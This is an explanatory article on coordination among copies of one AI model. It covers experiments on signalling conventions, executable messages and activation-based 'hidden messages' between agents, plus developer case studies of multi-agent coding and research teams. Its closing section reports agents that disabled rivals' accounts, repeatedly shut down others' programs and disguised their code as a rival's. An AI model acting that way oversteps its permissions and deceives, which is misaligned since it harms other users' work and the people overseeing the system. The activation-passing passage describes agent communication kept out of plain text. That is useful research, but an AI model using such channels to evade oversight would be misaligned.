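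Identical weights did not prevent this, because they determine only how probable each way of writing coordinates is in a given context, and the two copies had different contexts and separate random draws. Suppose a model puts the row first 80 per cent of the time, both when it writes coordinates and when it interprets them. If the two choices are independent, the copies will use different orders 32 per cent of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). Two different models that always put the row first would never have this mismatch.

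The reader can estimate how often a copy of itself would put the row first, but it can't work out which order this particular copy used. That order depended on the sender's random draw, so the reader needs a message to learn it. The sender could have specified the order by adding four words, "row first, then column".

Stronger models tended to include such words. When o3 opened a conversation, it set out a coordinate system, located the start, asked for the missing cells and proposed what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols on the map meant. In a second experiment, o3 wrote the opening message and a copy of a weaker model then took over. This one message greatly improved the weaker pair's results, although o3 had seen only half the maze.

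Davidson and colleagues also scored conversations from 53 pairings for how much the partners did to establish common ground, for example by sharing their maps at the start. Pairings with higher scores got further in the maze (a correlation of 0.69), and the correlation remained after adjusting for the models' strength. Copies of one model had 40 per cent lower odds of disagreeing than pairs of different models. When copies did disagree, they were as likely as the other pairs to disagree about conventions or strategy.

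### One bit with no agreed meaning

The game Cat and Dog reduces the problem to a single signal. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal but takes 5 points from the team. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can instead end the game, which earns the team a point or less.

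The light can carry the one bit that Bob needs, but "on means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well. If Alice and Bob use the same code, they earn 10 points, and if they don't, Bob guesses wrong and they lose 10. Let $q$ be the probability that they use the same code. Signalling then earns $20q - 10$ on average when Bob guesses, which beats the safe 5 points from removing the wall only if $q$ is above 3/4. If the copies pick a code independently, the model must pick the same code at least 85 per cent of the time.

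Gemini 3 Pro met this condition. Hayler and colleagues found that it consistently used "on means cat" and so coordinated well with itself. In its reasoning, it called the choice arbitrary and then justified it as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, argued just as confidently for "on means dog". Several other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw.

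In the standard version, the prompt tells the models to choose a strategy that will work with independently developed partners, which favours removing the wall. Hayler and colleagues also told each player, in another version, that its partner was an identical instance of itself. A model with a settled code could now use it and earn 10. GPT-5.2 had no such code, yet as Alice it went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. It switched on the light instead, whether it saw a cat or a dog. If Bob guesses after such a signal, the pair earns nothing on average. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed the wall over 95 per cent of the time in the standard version, but about half the time when they saw a dog in the identical-instance version.

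The models assumed that a copy would share their code but failed to check that they had one. Alice could have checked by asking herself what she would do if she saw the other animal. If she would switch on the light for either animal, even a perfect copy could not tell from the light which one she had seen.

Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs for the game, which had to specify both what Alice does and how Bob reads it. Programs from separate runs of GPT-5.2 scored 9.5 out of 10 when paired, so GPT-5.2 did have a code available. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored 10. Those of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5, so they mostly used opposite codes. Each of these figures comes from only three pairs of programs. Chirra and colleagues have since found far better compatibility between programs by newer models, in other games.

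Later models playing move by move still differ widely. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall 6 per cent of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 11 per cent at its highest. Between the same settings, Claude Opus 5 rose from 0 to 74 per cent and Grok 4.5 from 26 to 49 per cent. These figures measure how often the models used the light but not how consistently, so we can't infer from them how well two copies would do. Hayler and colleagues did not report the identical-instance version for these models.

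A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions solved the single-round game, with both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scoring exactly 5 with themselves in all 100 games. But the same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version with levers in place of animals, where players can reveal the answer once and then build a code on it. GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points and Grok 96 without the instruction, but both revealed the answer every round and scored 50 with it.

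### Messages that a program can carry out

If the copies have an agreed language, their messages can be both brief and reliable. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two agents in Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that someone has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them is supposed to make it. A should hand over planks if B is making the table, or the finished table if A is making it. Without a message from B, A can only guess which to hand over.

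In Zhu and colleagues' system, a message lists the steps the sender will take and the steps it asks its partner to take. Software checks that the two parts fit together before either agent acts. Zhu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary conversation, using the same DeepSeek model for both agents and including worked examples of both methods in the prompts.

| | Executable messages | Conversation |
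|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 768 of 768 | 766 of 768 |
| Text sent between agents | 113 bytes | 914 bytes |
| Tokens generated | 100 | 276 |
| Average time to agree | 4.3 seconds | 6.2 seconds |

Conversation worked almost perfectly in Minecraft, so the gain is in efficiency. Free conversation can also fail badly, as it did in the maze, but the Minecraft agents had shared names for every object and action, and examples of what an agreement looked like.

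In a test with small models trained for the purpose, messages that covered several steps at once raised success on new kinds of task from 91.3 to 98.1 per cent and cut the number of decisions by about a third.

In one test of a precise but wrong message, Zhu and colleagues replaced B's reply with the reply for the opposite arrangement. The agents reached agreement in 403 of 480 trials and carried out every agreement exactly, delivering the right product to the right place. They never completed the task, because the wrong agent had done the crafting. The software could check whether the agents followed their agreement, but checking whether the agreement was correct required B's private information.

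### Passing activations instead of words

Instead of text, copies could also exchange activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes as it reads its context and uses to calculate the probabilities of the next token. Because copies share the same weights, the receiving copy's later layers would process these numbers just as the sender's own would. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would mean something else.

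By the data-processing inequality, a sentence that a copy writes cannot contain more information about the copy's private facts than the activations it was computed from. It may contain much less, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A copy can avoid this loss by sending the private document itself, because the reader has the same weights and can compute from that text whatever the sender computed. Sending activations could save the reader that computation and may preserve details that a summary would leave out, but it cannot add any fact that is missing from the sender's full context.

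*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) tests sending activations between two agents, both running Dream-7B. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and revises it in several passes, instead of writing one token after another. The method compresses the sender's internal state into four lists of 128 numbers, which the receiver processes like extra tokens at the start of its input.

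In one task, similar to Chu and Shen's lookup, agent 0 was told which of ten entries it needed and agent 1 was given the table. With no messages, agent 0 was right 9.8 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing. With a hidden request and a hidden reply, it was always right. With a single exchange just before the answer, it was right 10.8 per cent of the time, because agent 1 had not received the request in time to look up the entry.

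The other task used school science questions with eight possible answers. Each agent received one of the two facts that supported the right one.

| What the receiver got | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 72.6% |
| Messages about a different question | 46.8% |
| Messages in four rounds | 80.8% |
| One message just before answering | 87.8% |

The drop to 46.8 per cent shows that the receiver used the messages' content and did not merely benefit from extra computation. One late message worked better than four rounds, probably because each agent could make sense of its own fact first.

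Although the copies shared weights, Gazzaev and colleagues had to train a small extra network for each task to compress and translate the activations. Using one on a different task brought no detectable benefit. On the science questions, part of the training rewarded messages from which a classifier could read the right answer. The messages may therefore have conveyed which of the eight options to choose more than they described the sender's fact, and a single letter of plain text could convey that choice. The researchers did not compare their method with text, so the experiment does not measure how much information is lost when copies communicate in words.

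## Reports from working teams of copies

Developers have run teams of copies for days or weeks on real software and research. Their reports are case studies, usually without a controlled comparison, and most come from companies that sell the models or tools. They cover conditions that the experiments leave out, such as copies changing the same files and nobody knowing in advance which copy will need which facts.

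### Sixteen copies and one compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux and passes 99 per cent of the tests in most standard test suites.

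Each copy worked on its own version of the code and sent finished changes to a shared Git repository. The team had no leader, and the copies could inform one another only through the code, progress notes and lock files in the repository. To claim a task, a copy added a lock file, which was a small text file naming the task. If two copies claimed the same task, Git accepted one claim and the other copy had to choose again.

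Each copy usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Copies with similar contexts will tend to find the same problem obvious, but at first this did little harm because hundreds of separate tests were failing, and a copy that found one taken could move on to another. Later, each copy tried to compile a different open-source program.

Compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single huge task. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 copies didn't help. Carlini doesn't say why the locks failed to prevent this. Perhaps a copy couldn't lock a bug it hadn't yet found, and locking the whole kernel would have left the others idle.

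He solved the problem without adding messages. A new test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of those files, and switching some of them back to GCC narrowed down the cause.

Suppose 20 files each trigger a different bug, and each copy tests a random 5 per cent of all files. Each copy then tests one of the 20 on average, and two copies have only about a 5 per cent chance of sharing any of them. The random selection gave the copies different contexts, which they had not got when they chose for themselves.

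Carlini measured the cost and the test results but did not compare the team with one copy using the same number of tokens, or with 16 copies that could not read one another's notes. A better model probably explains part of the success, since the previous version, Opus 4.5, could not compile any large real project.

### Copies that start in the same place

Agents in other teams have also made similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that came online together to build a game. Eighteen of them created a Git branch, a separate line of work, named "mvp-game-loop". Any two of the 30 agents picked at random had at least a 35 per cent chance of using the same name. In another test, each agent in a team had to build something impressive, and more than half chose either a program that simulates light or a compiler that can compile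 itself. They could have warned one another about problems, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared copies that started in the same place with copies that started in different places. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's answers. They ran their own experiments and shared results and code through a forum and a common store. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve.

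Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent in a week. When each copy's prompt suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point, the team recovered 97 per cent in five days. Without those suggestions, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas, even with the forum, and recovered less than 69 per cent, almost three times the human figure. This comparison varied the starting points and not the messages, so it doesn't measure what the forum contributed.

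### Leaders, workers and reviewers

The software company Cursor first tried a team of equals, with no leader to assign different work to each copy. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Lin describes how each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, locked it and claimed a task. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then replaced the locks with a rule that rejected changes based on an outdated version of the file. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

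Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design that Cursor settled on. Planners divide up the project and can give whole areas to subplanners. Each worker receives a task, whereas the copies in DivvyBench had to divide the targets themselves. Workers never communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it writes one handoff note describing what it did and any findings or concerns, and the software sends the note to the planner that set the task.

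Cursor's team of agents peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour during a week-long run building a web browser. The commit rate measures activity more than quality. The agents were also not all copies of one model, because Cursor had begun to choose a different model for each role.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a similar hierarchy for finding information. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 writes instructions for several copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which search in parallel and report back. Instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" were too vague. One worker studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each worker needed an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits to its task.

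Early versions of the agents distracted each other with too many updates. For long results such as code or reports, Anthropic recommends that workers save a file and send the leader only a reference to it. Retelling the contents at each stage would lose information and use more tokens.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, initially advised against such teams. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. Even if both have read the user's full request, they may choose clashing visual styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan concludes that agents should share their full histories, and that the simplest way to do this is to use a single agent.

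Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that teams could work if only one agent wrote the code and the others advised it. Cognition has a separate agent review Devin's code and finds that this works even when both run on the same model. The reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes), about 58 per cent of them severe.

The review works best when the reviewer starts without the coder's context. Yan points out that models make worse decisions in very long contexts, though an ideal reader could ignore the extra material. Yan also notes that a reviewer who hasn't seen the user's instructions is freer to question them. The coder then uses what it knows about the user's wishes to decide which reported bugs to fix.

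Cognition also lets a managing agent split large tasks among other agents. Managing agents tended to act as if the agents they launched already had the same information, and the launched agents did not by default report discoveries that the rest of the team needed. Anthropic measured a similar weakness by giving groups of four agents hidden-profile problems like those in HiddenBench. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

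### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. They proved that when a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, all on an internal model.

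OpenAI gave some groups versions of the problem that called for a proof and others versions that called for a disproof. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Agents could write only to others in their own group. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. They also gave the agents a solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours.

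The proof took 88 hours. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Dividing the agents into separate groups may have kept them from all settling on one approach. But OpenAI did not report a run in which the agents couldn't message each other or one in which they all worked in a single large group, and it switched to a version of the model with more training partway through.

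### Current advice on when copies should talk

A session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can launch subagents or an agent team. Subagents mainly report to the session that launched them, while team members can all write to each other and share a task list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends teams when members can work independently but benefit from comparing findings, as in research, code review or testing rival explanations of a bug. It recommends a single session or subagents for sequential steps, changes to the same file and work with many dependencies. Agent teams are still experimental and off by default.

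The suggested starting size is three to five members with five or six tasks each, and every member should have its own set of files. The launch prompt should include the task details, because a new member reads the project's standing documents but not the leader's conversation. UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents* warn against relying on separation alone. They list among common misunderstandings the beliefs that tasks with different names are safe to run in parallel and that separate working copies of the code eliminate conflicts.

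For a bug with an unknown cause, Anthropic suggests having five team members investigate different theories and try to disprove each other's. It argues that a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation, and that a theory that survives such a debate is much more likely to be right. It gives no measurements to support this. Experiments on debate between copies with the same context give little support for this approach, but these team members can run tests, so their messages can contain evidence that the others lack.

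### Three explanations of a reported gain

A team may do better than one copy simply because it uses more computation. Separate contexts may also help, since the members can together read more than fits into one context and each can concentrate on a smaller part. Or the messages themselves may help, because one member uses something another has found.

Controlled comparisons can separate these explanations. Giving a single copy the team's token budget, as Tran and Kiela did, tests whether computation alone is enough. Splitting the same budget among several copies that can't exchange messages, and having a program combine their results, would show what separate contexts add. Letting those copies write to each other, with everything else unchanged, would measure what the messages add.

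Anthropic reports that its multi-agent research system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal test. A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat, so the research system probably used nearly four times as much computation as the single agent. On a different test, of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens.

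That correlation doesn't prove that a single agent with four times the tokens would have done as well. An agent may use more tokens because it has found more leads, and a single agent has a limited context. The effects of extra computation and separate contexts are hard to distinguish here, because the separate contexts allowed the system to use the extra tokens.

Anthropic also counted tokens when it used agents to search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. One team of 45 agents had identical prompts and reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each on an assigned part of the projects' core code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 flaws per million tokens for the team and 3.2 for the independent agents.

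But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's apparent advantage therefore came from being free to search where flaws were easier to find. The forum may have helped the agents find those places and specialise, but measuring how much would require a comparison with a team that had the same freedom but could not communicate.

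The builders' other comparisons also changed several things at once, or left the messages as they were:

| Report | Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini, compiler | Kernel work before and after the random split | The files each copy tested |
| Anthropic, nine researchers | Same or different starting points | The prompts |
| Lin, browser | Equal agents, then planners and workers | Roles, channels, instructions and models |
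| Yan, code review | Reviewer with or without the coder's context | What the reviewer had read |

Builders have little reason to run the missing comparisons. They want a finished product, so they change whatever seems to be going wrong. Repeating a long project without messages could cost as much as the original. Builders are also more likely to publish the designs that worked.

### The cost of shared files

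Long projects reveal coordination problems that question-answering experiments can't. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. As the teams grew, the share of pull requests that became part of the game fell, most steeply with two older models. Eighty agents running on Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked in shared files and still completed a high share of their pull requests. All the games were bad, so smoother coordination did not produce a better game.

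Strict checking can make conflicts worse. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole team, and many agents would try to fix it at once and overwrite each other's work. Lin found that the team got more done if it tolerated a small, steady number of errors and cleaned up at the end.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a similar trade-off. Jarred Sumner used 64 Claude agents, 16 on each of four working copies of the code, to translate about 535,000 lines into Rust. He barred the agents from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool. The translation took two days, and every commit went through two reviews, but at the end nothing compiled. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours.

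Conflicts can also come from the instructions. Anthropic told three instances of one model to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some disabled the others' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, or disguised their own code as a rival's.

Many of these conflicts ended once the agents realised that the others were following different instructions. They left notes in the shared files or attached explanations to their changes, then agreed to stop and asked a human to decide. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though some agents had locked the others out before that. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.
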